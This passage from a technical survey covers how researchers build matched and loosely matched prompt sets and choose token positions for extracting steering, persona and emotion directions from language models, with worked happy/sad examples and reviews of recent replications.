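1. picks two types, such as singular and plural;
2. picks a subject of each type and the verb form that should follow it;
3. picks one option for each remaining slot and puts it in both sentences.

They removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful grammar. They dropped two of the 33 tests because these gave no usable grammatical pairs, merged six tests on reflexive pronouns into three, and added a task on pronoun gender, which left 29 tasks. For each task, they sampled 200 pairs and added every pair again with its members swapped, for 400 training examples. They made 100 test examples in the same way from another 50 pairs, none of which shared a sentence with the training set.

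Because of the swapping, each sentence serves once as the starting sentence. When the researchers grouped the starting sentences by type to take a difference in means, both groups therefore contained the same prepositions and second nouns in the same proportions. However, filling the slots in different combinations adds no new vocabulary, so the 200 pairs cover less of English than 200 pairs with independently chosen words would.

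### What the directions did

To test a direction, Arora and colleagues gave one sentence its partner's value along that direction and left everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If $x$ is the starting sentence, $x'$ its partner and $v$ the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$a(x) + \big[(a(x') - a(x)) \cdot v\big]\, v.$$

They then measured how far this moved the model from the first sentence's continuation towards the partner's. For the author pair, the effect is

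$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{are})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{is})} - \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{are})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{is})}.$$

At each layer, they took the average effect in the region where it was largest, then averaged these values over layers. They compared seven ways to find a direction in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. One of them, distributed alignment search, starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the swap produce the partner's continuation as reliably as possible. The other six don't use the model's output.

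This gives the learned direction an advantage that may have little to do with how the model handles grammar. To measure it, the researchers ran a control task in which the correct continuations were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". The sentences stayed in the same two groups. They subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and called the result selectivity. These are the averages over all tasks in the model with 6.9 billion parameters:

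| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 2.91 multiplies the odds of the partner's continuation by about 18, and an effect of 9.95 by about 21,000. But the learned direction scores below both the probe and the difference in means on selectivity. The selectivity scores of those two methods are close to their effects, because their directions depend on the sentences and not on the words that follow.

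Results from the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, are another reason to distrust the largest effects. Replacing the whole activation with the partner's had an average effect of 1.40. The difference in means, a single direction, had an effect of 1.04, and the learned direction had an effect of 3.94. The learned direction changed the output nearly three times as much as the entire partner activation, so it must be doing more than transferring what distinguishes the two sentences. On one task about the word "ever", this model was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but the learned direction still had an effect of 5.50, compared with 0.10 for both the probe and the difference in means.

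The probe had a larger average effect than the difference in means in every model, usually by a modest amount, but the gap was wide on some tasks. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two methods scored almost the same on verb agreement across a relative clause (3.38 and 3.36), but the probe scored much higher on pronoun gender (2.95 and 1.09), where the sentences differ in a first name such as John or Jane. Names differ in many ways besides gender, and a probe can give those differences less weight. This explanation fits the earlier example of a noisy second coordinate, but Arora and colleagues didn't test it.

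They also traced where the effect occurs. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", "No" allows the sentence to continue with "any". In the 1-billion-parameter model, this information moves from "No" to "that" in early layers, then to "has" and finally to "landed". During training, the model first learned to carry it directly to the end of the sentence and later to pass it through the words in between. The best place to read a direction can therefore be several words after the only word that differs.

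All seven methods used the same matched pairs, so the benchmark compares estimators but doesn't test how well loosely matched sentences would work. It does show that a simple difference in means over matched pairs finds directions the model uses.

### Filler-gap and multilingual materials in 2026

If every pair uses the same few words, a direction may represent those words. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, designed their materials to reduce this risk. They studied filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". They used seven filler-gap constructions, with several fillers and several possible continuations. They also included eight constructions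 that allow words like "any", and a control about capital cities in which the related words are a similar distance apart.

One of their test sets used the same vocabulary as the training set, and another used entirely different words. Results from distributed alignment search fluctuated a lot on the new words. Activation patching, which copies the partner's activation at one component and involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets. With patching, they found that a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, handled all the filler-gap constructions, but they found no shared mechanism for "any". They didn't include the difference in means in this comparison. It doesn't optimise the output either, so it should be less prone to this kind of overfitting, but it can still pick up a property of the particular words in the sentences used to compute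 it.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 15 languages and three constructions. The researchers learned a direction in one language and tested whether it changed the model's grammar in another. Not every language fits every construction (Chinese has no number agreement, for example), so only seven languages appear in all three. They used two main controls, one with arbitrary continuations and one that applied each direction to a different construction. Directions transferred significantly better between languages than to the controls. Following Kumon and Yanaka, they also tried new grammatical continuations, except for pronoun gender, where they did not have suitable alternatives in every language.

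Their pronoun sentences show why researchers should check a model's behaviour before extracting directions from it. "James lied because" can continue with "she" if an earlier sentence mentioned Mary. The models still chose the expected continuation at least 90% of the time on 115 of 128 templates, and the researchers trained only on items the model got right.

Boguraev and colleagues analysed transfer with a mixed-effects model and found that it was stronger between languages with similar syntax. They treated the language models and the languages as samples. But each score came from a set of 100 test pairs, so the analysis leaves out variation between sentences, and Clark's objection still applies to them.

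### How researchers build pairs for concepts

Zeng and colleagues used the same template for nearly every sentence, except that people in the colour concept are "dressed in" red or blue. This controls the frame, but they can't tell from these sentences whether the vector depends on it.

They did run one check beyond the template, using happy/sad pairs of images. They generated 100 pictures and had an image editor make the person in each look happier or sadder without changing anything else. Fewer than 5% of the edits across all concepts failed, and they redid those. The images share no template or mood words with the sentences, so neither could explain agreement between the text and image vectors. In one model, the happy/sad text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.47 in the middle layers, far above what random directions give. In the other two models the cosines were 0.09 and 0.02, although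 the text vectors still steered images in those models. The evidence that the single template captured a general mood direction is therefore good in one model and mixed in the others.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used fewer but more varied pairs. For each concept, a language-model agent wrote 25 pairs that differed only in the word carrying the concept, such as "she" and "he" in a sentence about a doctor calling back. The researchers instructed it to vary the grammar, professions and subject matter, and to include both questions and statements, so that the direction wouldn't depend on one kind of sentence. They took the difference in means as the direction and scored each new text by the highest projection of any token onto it.

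They tested this on ten concepts, such as references to JSON objects in programming. The score was the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Directions from 25 pairs scored 0.892 overall and 0.856 against hard negatives, which are texts on a related topic that avoid the concept. A language model trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.877 and 0.756. The directions' smaller drop on hard negatives suggests that the pairs isolated the concept from its usual topic fairly well. But each concept had only two to eight hard negatives, and Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't try 25 pairs from a single frame, so the effect of varying the frames is unknown.

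A third approach checks generated pairs automatically. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) needed directions for sentence structure, such as active versus passive voice, to place a hidden mark in a model's text. They too rejected BLiMP's pairs because one sentence in each is ungrammatical. Instead, they had a language model write pairs with the same meaning but different forms for 14 types of structure. A semantic parser then converted each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and they used the graphs to confirm that both sentences in a pair had the same meaning.

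Harel-Canada and Sahai also spread their pairs over finance, biology, sports, fiction and news, and favoured internal features that responded consistently across all five. This makes subject area a factor in the design, whereas many researchers would rely on its effects averaging out.

Their parser check would need to change for happy and sad pairs, whose meanings are supposed to differ. It should require the two graphs to match everywhere except at the mood word. This would catch a generated pair in which the happy teacher has won a prize and the sad teacher hasn't, but it could miss differences in tense or articles, which graphs of this kind leave out.

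### Building a small happy/sad set

The following set applies these rules with 12 items. It starts with three frames, which mention the setting before the mood word and end in the same way for both moods:

- **Frame A:** At the {setting}, the {person} was {mood} all afternoon.
- **Frame B:** People at the {setting} noticed that the {person} looked {mood} that day.
- **Frame C:** Photographs from the {setting} show the {mood} {person} by the door.

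Because the two sentences share an ending, a researcher can read the activation at an identical token in that ending. The section on token positions discusses whether to use that token or the mood word itself.

The next step is to choose mood words. Using four pairs makes it possible to partly balance word frequency. The happy word is more common in "happy"/"gloomy" and "delighted"/"heartbroken", while the sad word is more common in "cheerful"/"sad" and "overjoyed"/"devastated". The words in each pair also roughly match in strength, so that the happy moods aren't more intense overall than the sad ones.

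Then come 12 people whose jobs don't suggest a mood. Each person appears in one item, and every word pair appears once in every frame:

| Mood words | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy / gloomy | teacher | driver | nurse |
| delighted / heartbroken | baker | tailor | lawyer |
| cheerful / sad | farmer | singer | pilot |
| overjoyed / devastated | waiter | student | plumber |

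Finally, each item crosses mood with setting, using "wedding" and "funeral". The teacher item, for example, has one sentence with a happy teacher and one with a gloomy teacher for each setting. Twelve items with four conditions each give 48 sentences, or 24 pairs. Each person, frame and setting appears equally often in the happy and sad sets.

Many candidates fail along the way:

| Candidate | Problem |
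|---|---|
| "content" as a happy word | It is also a noun, as in the content of a letter |
| "blue" as a sad word | It usually means a colour |
| "unhappy" as a sad word | It contains "happy" and a negation |
| "clown" or "widow" as the person | The word already suggests a mood |
| "an overjoyed waiter" with "a devastated waiter" | The article differs too |
| "The smiling teacher was {mood}" | The frame gives away one of the moods |

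The remaining sentences still need to be checked with the model's tokenizer, which may split "overjoyed" into two tokens but keep "devastated" whole, shifting the later tokens by one position. The average log frequency of the four happy words should also be close to that of the four sad ones. Making the happy word more common in half the pairs isn't enough, because "happy" is so much more common than "gloomy" that this one pair could outweigh the others. Replacing "gloomy" with "upset" would narrow the gap, if raters take "upset" to mean sad rather than angry.

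Raters then judge all 48 sentences for mood and naturalness. If they find one sentence odd, the researcher should replace the whole item, since deleting only that sentence would unbalance the sets. The model's probabilities show whether the happy words are as unexpected on average as the sad ones.

After extraction, the 2×2 layout gives one interaction vector per item. Flipping the signs of 12 vectors produces 4,096 combinations, few enough to try them all. The researcher can also compute a separate direction for each of the four pairs of mood words and compare them. If the directions agree poorly, the set needs more mood words, and adding occupations such as nurse and plumber won't help. The researcher can then leave out one word pair or one frame at a time and test whether a direction built from the rest still separates happy from sad in the omitted sentences.

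This set handles topic, frame and expectedness much better than the single template does, with about a quarter as many pairs. Every sentence still uses an adjective to name the mood, so the specific adjectives remain a possible confound.

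## Collecting loosely matched prompts at scale

The small set in the previous section depends on English having adjectives, such as "cheerful" and "gloomy", that fit the same slot in a sentence. Many behaviours have no such pair. Swapping "empathetic" for "cold" in a sentence about a teacher contrasts two descriptions of a person, but someone who wants to steer a chatbot needs the direction along which the chatbot's own replies become more empathetic. Finding that direction requires examples of both empathetic and cold replies, which will also differ in many of their words.

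Varied prompts also keep a direction from depending on one phrasing, because each wording has little effect on an average over hundreds of situations.

Language models can produce this variety with little effort. *PERSONA* (2026) compares several models that write the contrasting instructions used to extract personality vectors from Llama 3 8B. On a personality benchmark, steering scored 8.93 with instructions from a very small Qwen model and 9.60 with instructions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models compared. Activation addition scored 8.20.

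### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as directions for character traits that a program can extract from a plain-language description of the trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used the method to predict the personality of custom chatbots. For each trait, such as empathy, they:

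1. had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, one asking for compassion and close listening, for example, and the other for detachment and a focus on facts;
2. had it write 40 questions that would bring out the trait or its absence, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job;
3. ran Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on every question with every system prompt, which gave 400 responses;
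4. had GPT-4.1-mini rate each response for the trait from 0 to 100, and kept positive responses above 50 and negative ones below 50;
5. averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and took the difference in means between the two sets.

The section on token positions discusses the choice of response tokens.

The same steps would work with the opposed happy and sad instructions from the first section. The design balances the questions by asking each one equally often with both kinds of instruction. Using five pairs of instructions also reduces the influence of any one wording. The replies can still differ in length, style and content, and adding more questions won't remove a consistent difference, such as sad replies usually being shorter. The instruction is another consistent difference. It stays in the context while the model writes, so the activations may partly represent having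 been told to be happy.

The judge removes responses in which the model ignored its instruction, but this can leave the happy and sad sets with different mixes of questions. Suppose 10 of the 40 questions are about bereavement, and the model won't answer them happily. The judge rejects the happy replies to those questions and accepts the sad ones. If every other reply passes, bereavement makes up none of the happy set and a quarter of the sad set, so the happy-minus-sad vector contains minus 0.25 times the effect of bereavement.

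*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a filter that avoids this problem by keeping a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. Each remaining question therefore contributes to both sides. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a variant that adds a minimum coherence score. This removes garbled replies, but they could be more common on one side, so this filter also works best when applied to whole pairs.

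Once the process is automatic, it is easy to repeat for many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 of them, with 40 prompts each. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method for 275 roles, including a jester, an oracle and a hive. They combined five system prompts for each role with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Sharing the questions matters because most of the variation between replies has little to do with character. In ordinary chat responses, the main components of the role vectors explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations, and the researchers think the rest reflects content and syntax. But they kept any role with at least ten responses that passed the judge, so some role vectors may come from a small and unbalanced selection of the questions.

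### Emotion vectors from stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, then extracted the emotion directions from the same model. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

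The prompt forbids the word for the emotion and its direct synonyms, so the story has to convey the feeling through behaviour, body language, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Two of the published examples are about a childhood friend who has forgotten the main character. In the "desperate" story, Marcus has lost his job and his wife while pursuing the friend, and a security guard leads him away from her office. In the "sad" story, Vanessa takes flowers to the friend's gallery opening, where he asks if she is a collector, and she walks back out into the rain.

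These stories share a topic but differ in most other details. Differences in names and places should average out over 1,200 stories, but differences that correlate with the emotion won't. If desperate characters lose their jobs more often than sad ones across the collection, job loss will be part of the difference between the two vectors.

Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so a topic's effect cancels if it is the same for all emotions. But the effect will sometimes differ between emotions. For example, one topic is a tenant who receives an eviction notice, and a happy story about that needs some unusual reason for the tenant to be pleased. This is the same interaction as in the previous section's example of the happy guest at the funeral, but spread over 100 topics, some of which suit happiness better than sadness.

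To turn the stories into vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers corrected them using neutral text.

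### Removing what varies in neutral text

For the correction, they ran the model on dialogues written to contain no emotion at all, in which a person asks an AI assistant for help with code, facts or practical tasks. They then found the principal components of the activations, taking enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. If the columns of $U$ are these components, the corrected vector is

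$$\tilde v = (I - UU^\top)\,v,$$

which is $v$ with everything along those components removed. The reasoning is that a direction along which emotionless text varies a lot probably represents something other than emotion.

The correction can only remove confounds that vary in the neutral text. In the earlier example, 70% of the happy texts and 30% of the sad ones shared a topic, which limited the cosine to 0.78 regardless of the amount of data. If the topic's direction were one of the neutral components, removing it would raise that limit to 1.00. If the neutral texts never mentioned the topic, the correction would probably leave the bias in place. Neutral dialogues about code may therefore remove little of the bias caused by topics like job loss or rain.

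The correction can also remove part of the concept. If a neutral component had a cosine of 0.5 with the true happiness direction, even a perfect estimate of that direction would have a cosine of only 0.87 with it after the correction.

How much the correction matters seems to depend on the data. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced some fluctuation between tokens, but their main results held without it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. There, the correction raised the correlation between the vectors' first principal component and human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72.

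The effect was much larger in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). Khan, Ather and colleagues computed vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models, using GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments not balanced by topic. They used 12,810 neutral comments for the correction, which raised the probability that a comment with an emotion ranked above one without it from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one, averaged over emotions and layers. They also combined the vectors into a single direction from negative to positive emotions. Before the correction, steering along this direction changed the models' sentiment judgments less than the strongest of 50 random directions did, but after the correction it changed them more than any of the 50 did.

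At the layers they used for steering, the correction removed one component, which explained more than 99% of the variance in the neutral comments. Khan and colleagues don't identify this component, but it may be related to comment length. In many language models the first token has a far larger activation than the others, so it affects an average over all tokens more in a short comment than in a long one. Starting the average at the 50th token, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, would avoid this.

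Khan and colleagues also trained probes to predict the sentiment of tweets from each tweet's scores on the eight vectors. The correction didn't help these probes. In the smaller model, accuracy was 88.7% without it and 88.0% with it. A probe can weight the eight scores so that a component they share cancels, which isn't possible with one vector alone, so the correction matters more for steering.

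*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses the same procedure with 23 emotions and 250 neutral stories. With the corrected vectors, the right emotion had an average rank of 3.9 on held-out stories, compared with 12 for random guessing. This shows that the vectors distinguish the emotions, but without a figure for the uncorrected vectors, it doesn't show that the correction helped. Neutral stories may be better than neutral dialogues for this correction, since their activations should vary in some of the same ways as those of the emotional stories. The section on confounds from loose prompts covers other methods, including contrastive covariance steering.

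### What to subtract when there is no matched negative

Unlike happiness, a jester or a feeling of nostalgia has no obvious opposite, so the researcher has to choose something else to subtract.

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the emotions, and Khan and colleagues subtracted the mean of the other seven. These give the same direction. If $\mu_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$ and there are $K$ emotions,

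$$\mu_e - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mu_k \;=\; \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\mu_e - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq e}\mu_k\right).$$

Including the emotion in its own baseline only shortens the vector, by an eighth for eight emotions and by less than 1% for 171.

Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset is the same thing if every emotion has equally many texts, as in the story collection. Otherwise the common emotions dominate. With 100 happy texts, 100 sad ones and 800 angry ones, happy minus the dataset mean is

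$$0.9\,\mu_{\text{happy}} - 0.1\,\mu_{\text{sad}} - 0.8\,\mu_{\text{angry}},$$

which is mostly a contrast between happiness and anger. Averaging the three emotion means first would give sadness and anger equal weight.

Even then, the baseline depends on which emotions are on the list. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten groups, 29 fell into a group for fear and overwhelm and only 4 into one for weariness. Fear therefore has about seven times as much weight in the mean as weariness, and the vector for "happy" represents happiness compared with this mixture.

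A neutral set avoids the dependence on a list but has a different problem. Happy and sad stories both contain emotion, and subtracting neutral text leaves that shared part in both vectors. Suppose the happy mean is $\mu_0 + g + h$ and the sad mean is $\mu_0 + g - h$. Here $\mu_0$ is the neutral mean, $g$ is what emotional text has in common, and $h$ is the difference we want. If $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two vectors is

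$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

It is positive whenever the shared part is longer than the difference.

In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) subtracted the mean for neutral text and found no model in which opposite emotions had a negative cosine. The lowest value for happy and sad was 0.32, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In the formula above, this would make $g$ about 1.4 times as long as $h$. Jeong attributes the result to this model's activations all pointing in similar directions. The choice of baseline could also produce it, as could chance peculiarities of the neutral texts, since both vectors have the same neutral mean subtracted.

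The vectors still worked for steering. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons, so a vector can make text happier without being the opposite of the sad vector. For a happy/sad direction, though, subtracting the sad mean from the happy mean is simpler and gives $2h$ regardless of $\mu_0$ and $g$.

Lu and colleagues had a similar choice between two baselines. Subtracting the model's default replies from a jester's replies would leave both what is specific to a jester and what all role-playing has in common, so they subtracted the mean over all roles when comparing roles with each other. They also wanted to study the shared part, which would be an unwanted $g$ in a jester vector. For this they took the default replies minus the mean over all roles as a separate direction, called the Assistant Axis.

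### What the replications found

Most replications of the emotion stories check whether the vectors are arranged like human emotions. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm they are). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings, and the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal ratings. Hollowell got 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma. The valence result was stable, but the arousal result depended on the long list of emotions, and its typical correlation fell to 0.43 with random sets of 27.

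The choice of stories also matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories for every emotion, then extracted vectors from both models with each set. Valence correlations peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. Arousal correlations reached 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model the vectors came from. They suspect that Gemma's stories contain clearer signs of arousal, but they haven't analysed the text. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, because they have only one set of stories from each model.

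Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from stories by three writers and from four sets of images. They compared how the six vectors were arranged relative to each other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The median similarity was 0.95 between different models given the same source, but 0.66 between different sources in the same model. This suggests that the choice of texts or images can matter more than the choice of model. However, the comparison between sources includes stories against photographs, and one set of photographs accounts for many of the largest differences, so the difference between two story writers would probably be smaller.

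In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) also found that emotion vectors were arranged similarly across five model families, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 when the passages and procedure stayed the same. In a procedure based on generated stories, varying eight choices, including the number of prompts, the layer and the baseline, reduced the correlation to about 0.02 or 0.03 in both models tested. Valence appears in every large replication, but the finer arrangement of the vectors depends heavily on the procedure used to make them.

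### Stories compared with one-word pairs

Zeng and colleagues used the sentences "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad", which differ only in the emotion word. The emotion stories are almost the reverse, because they leave that word out and let nearly everything else vary.

| Property | Persona vectors | Emotion stories | One-word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | same questions, before filtering | same 100 topics | same 100 subjects |
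| Emotion word | in the instruction, and possibly in the reply | banned | the only difference |
| Sentence structure | free | free | fixed |
| Length | free | roughly a paragraph | fixed, if both words have as many tokens |
| Narrator | usually the model itself | a mix of first and third person, in uncontrolled proportions | third person |
| Events and behaviour | free | free within the topic | none |

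The ban appears to work. Of the 300 new stories Hollowell read, none contained the word for its own emotion, and 298 clearly conveyed that emotion. In Sofroniew and colleagues' results, the happy vector still made the model more likely to produce "excited" and "happ", a fragment of "happy". So the vector is linked to the word even though the stories were written without it.

But the rest of the vocabulary differs between emotions. Hollowell looked up the model's initial vector for each token in the stories, before any layer had used the context, and ran the same procedure on those vectors. The first component already correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. Much of the arrangement can therefore come from which words the stories contain. A story vector can respond to typical words as well as to the emotion, which isn't necessarily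 a fault, since tears are good evidence of sadness.

Banning the emotion word may make words for physical signs more common, because the writer has to rely on those signs to convey the emotion. In two of the five published stories for "nervous", a character wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans, and so does a character in one of the stories for "desperate". Hollowell searched 47,274 other documents for the passages that most strongly activated sixteen fear-related vectors. The top 20 passages for each vector gave 320 results in total, but these included only 72 distinct activation peaks. Hollowell compares the group of vectors to a detector for racing hearts.

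With 1,200 stories per emotion, this kind of bias is probably a bigger problem than noise. At the noise level from the earlier worked comparison, where the concept effect has length 1, the noise variance of a happy/sad direction would be 50/1,200, or about 0.04. With nine stories per emotion, as in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, it would be about 5.6. A later section covers how quickly the benefit of more data runs out.

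For a single happy/sad direction, a researcher would need only the 2,400 happy and sad stories out of the 205,200. The resulting vector would favour emotion that the reader has to infer from behaviour, whereas one from the one-word pairs would favour statements that name the emotion. The stories could bias the direction toward physical details such as sweaty palms, which the pairs lack, while the pairs could bias it toward the words "happy" and "sad", which the stories don't contain. If the two directions had a high cosine similarity, neither bias could easily explain it.

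## Choosing the token position

The one-word pairs and the emotion stories also differ in where the researchers read the activations. Zeng and colleagues read them at a single token, the mood word, while Sofroniew and colleagues averaged them over all tokens from the 50th onwards. If the two happy/sad directions differed, the choice of token could be the reason, even if both sets of texts were good.

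### What an activation contains at each position

The sentences "At the wedding, the teacher was happy all afternoon" and "At the wedding, the teacher was gloomy all afternoon" differ by one word. Most language models use causal attention, so their activations at each token don't depend on later tokens. The two sentences therefore produce identical activations at every layer up to and including the token "was", and subtracting them gives zero.

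"Happy" and "gloomy" are the differing tokens. The activation there is the initial lookup $e(x_t)$ plus the updates $u_k(t)$ up to layer $\ell$:

$$a_\ell(t) = e(x_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_k(t).$$

The difference at the mood word is then

$$e(\text{happy}) - e(\text{gloomy}) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(u_k^{+}(t) - u_k^{-}(t)\right).$$

The first two terms contain whatever the model stores about the words themselves, such as their spelling and frequency, as well as their mood. This part stays in the total at every layer unless a later update cancels it.

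"All" and "afternoon" come after the mood word and are shared by both sentences. Their lookups cancel, so any difference comes from updates in which attention has carried something forward from the mood word. Using these later tokens removes a lot of detail about the word, though attention can also carry the word's identity forward. The disadvantage is a weaker signal, since the model is less likely to keep the teacher's mood at "all" if it doesn't help to predict what comes next.

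The better token in this trade-off can depend on the number of pairs. In the earlier worked comparison, minimal pairs with a concept effect of length 1 and a shared bias of length 1 reached a cosine of 0.63 with the true direction at 10 pairs and 0.70 at 100. Suppose those were the values at the mood word, and that at "afternoon" the concept effect shrinks to 0.4 and the bias to 0.1 while the noise stays the same. The cosine at "afternoon" would be lower than at the mood word with 10 pairs (0.49) but higher with 100 (0.85).

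The "last token" can be the word that differs between the prompts or a token they share. In "a teacher is happy", it is the mood word. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) also describes personality directions read at the last token, using 200 sentence pairs per trait matched for length, topic and syntax. If those sentences end in a full stop, the last token is shared and the difference contains no lookup.

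The best position also depends on the layer. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction at every layer and every position in their sentence templates. The directions that changed the model's grammar were at early positions in early layers, middle positions in middle layers, and the final position in later layers. A researcher who fixes the layer first and then compares tokens may only find the best token for that layer.

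### Aligning pairs whose words split differently

If the tokenizer splits "overjoyed" but not "devastated", the waiter sentences from the small happy/sad set look like this from the seventh token on:

| Token number | Happy sentence | Sad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | was | was |
| 8 | over | devastated |
| 9 | joyed | all |
| 10 | all | afternoon |
| 11 | afternoon | . |
| 12 | . | |

Code that reads token 9 in both sentences would subtract the activation at "all" from the activation at "joyed". Counting from the end fixes this, because the third token from the end is "all" in both sentences. The "all" in the happy sentence is still one position later, which can change its activation slightly.

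The strictest solution is to reject such pairs. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) required all five word boundaries in its sentence pairs to fall at the same token positions, and every token after the subject to be identical. This makes every position comparable, but it restricts the vocabulary. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) notes that tokenizers split words that were less frequent in the training data. For example, "Purple" becomes "Pur" and "ple". Keeping only whole words would leave mostly common ones.

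Researchers can keep mood words that the tokenizer splits by averaging the activations over all of the word's tokens, as Boguraev and colleagues did when a template position covered several tokens. The first token alone is a bad choice because, if "overjoyed" is split into "over" and "joyed", the model has not yet processed "joyed" when it reaches "over". By the last token the model has processed the whole word, but that token's embedding represents only "joyed", which may also appear in other words.

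For shared tokens after the mood word, the researcher can instead balance the shift in position across pairs. If the happy word is one token longer in half the pairs and the sad word is one token longer in the other half, the effect of position roughly cancels in the mean difference. The effect remains in the individual differences, so it can still distort a principal component.

A simple way to catch alignment mistakes is to check where the difference within a pair is zero. It should be zero, apart from rounding, at every token before the mood word. At shared tokens after the mood word, it should be zero before the first layer, provided the model doesn't add position vectors to its token embeddings. A larger difference in either case probably means the code is reading the wrong token.

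### Template tokens at the end of a prompt

Chat models wrap each message in a template. The user's text is usually followed by a marker that ends the user's turn and a header that starts the assistant's. These tokens are the same in every prompt and come after everything the user wrote, so they are convenient even for loosely matched prompts with no other words in common. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) warns that the number of template tokens varies between models and can change the best position. It's therefore safer to specify a token by its role than by its distance from the end of the prompt.

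In an ordinary language model, template tokens before the user's message are useless for extracting concept directions, because causal attention prevents them from depending on what follows. Diffusion language models don't have this restriction. They start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, processing the whole sequence at once. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found that some tokens before the user's message in these models gave refusal directions almost as effective as those from the tokens after it. This supports the explanation that causal attention makes the early tokens uninformative in ordinary models.

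Two positions at the end of the same prompt can give directions for different concepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, from 2025, compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template. The model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the researchers separated harm from refusal by looking at harmful requests it had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, while at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other accepted requests.

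This could also happen if the model had misjudged the exceptions, so the researchers tested the directions by steering. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the direction from the end of the instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the direction from the end of the prompt generally left it at "No", although that direction does make the model refuse requests. So the first direction seems to represent harmfulness and the second mainly refusal, even though both can come from the same harmful and harmless prompts.

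A happy/sad direction could have the same ambiguity. Suppose the positive prompts are messages from happy users and the negative ones are from sad users. The last token of the message may represent the user's mood, while the last template token may represent the tone of the reply the model is about to write. A sad message often calls for a warm reply, so the two directions may differ. Matching the messages more closely wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

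### Four template tokens and 512 concepts

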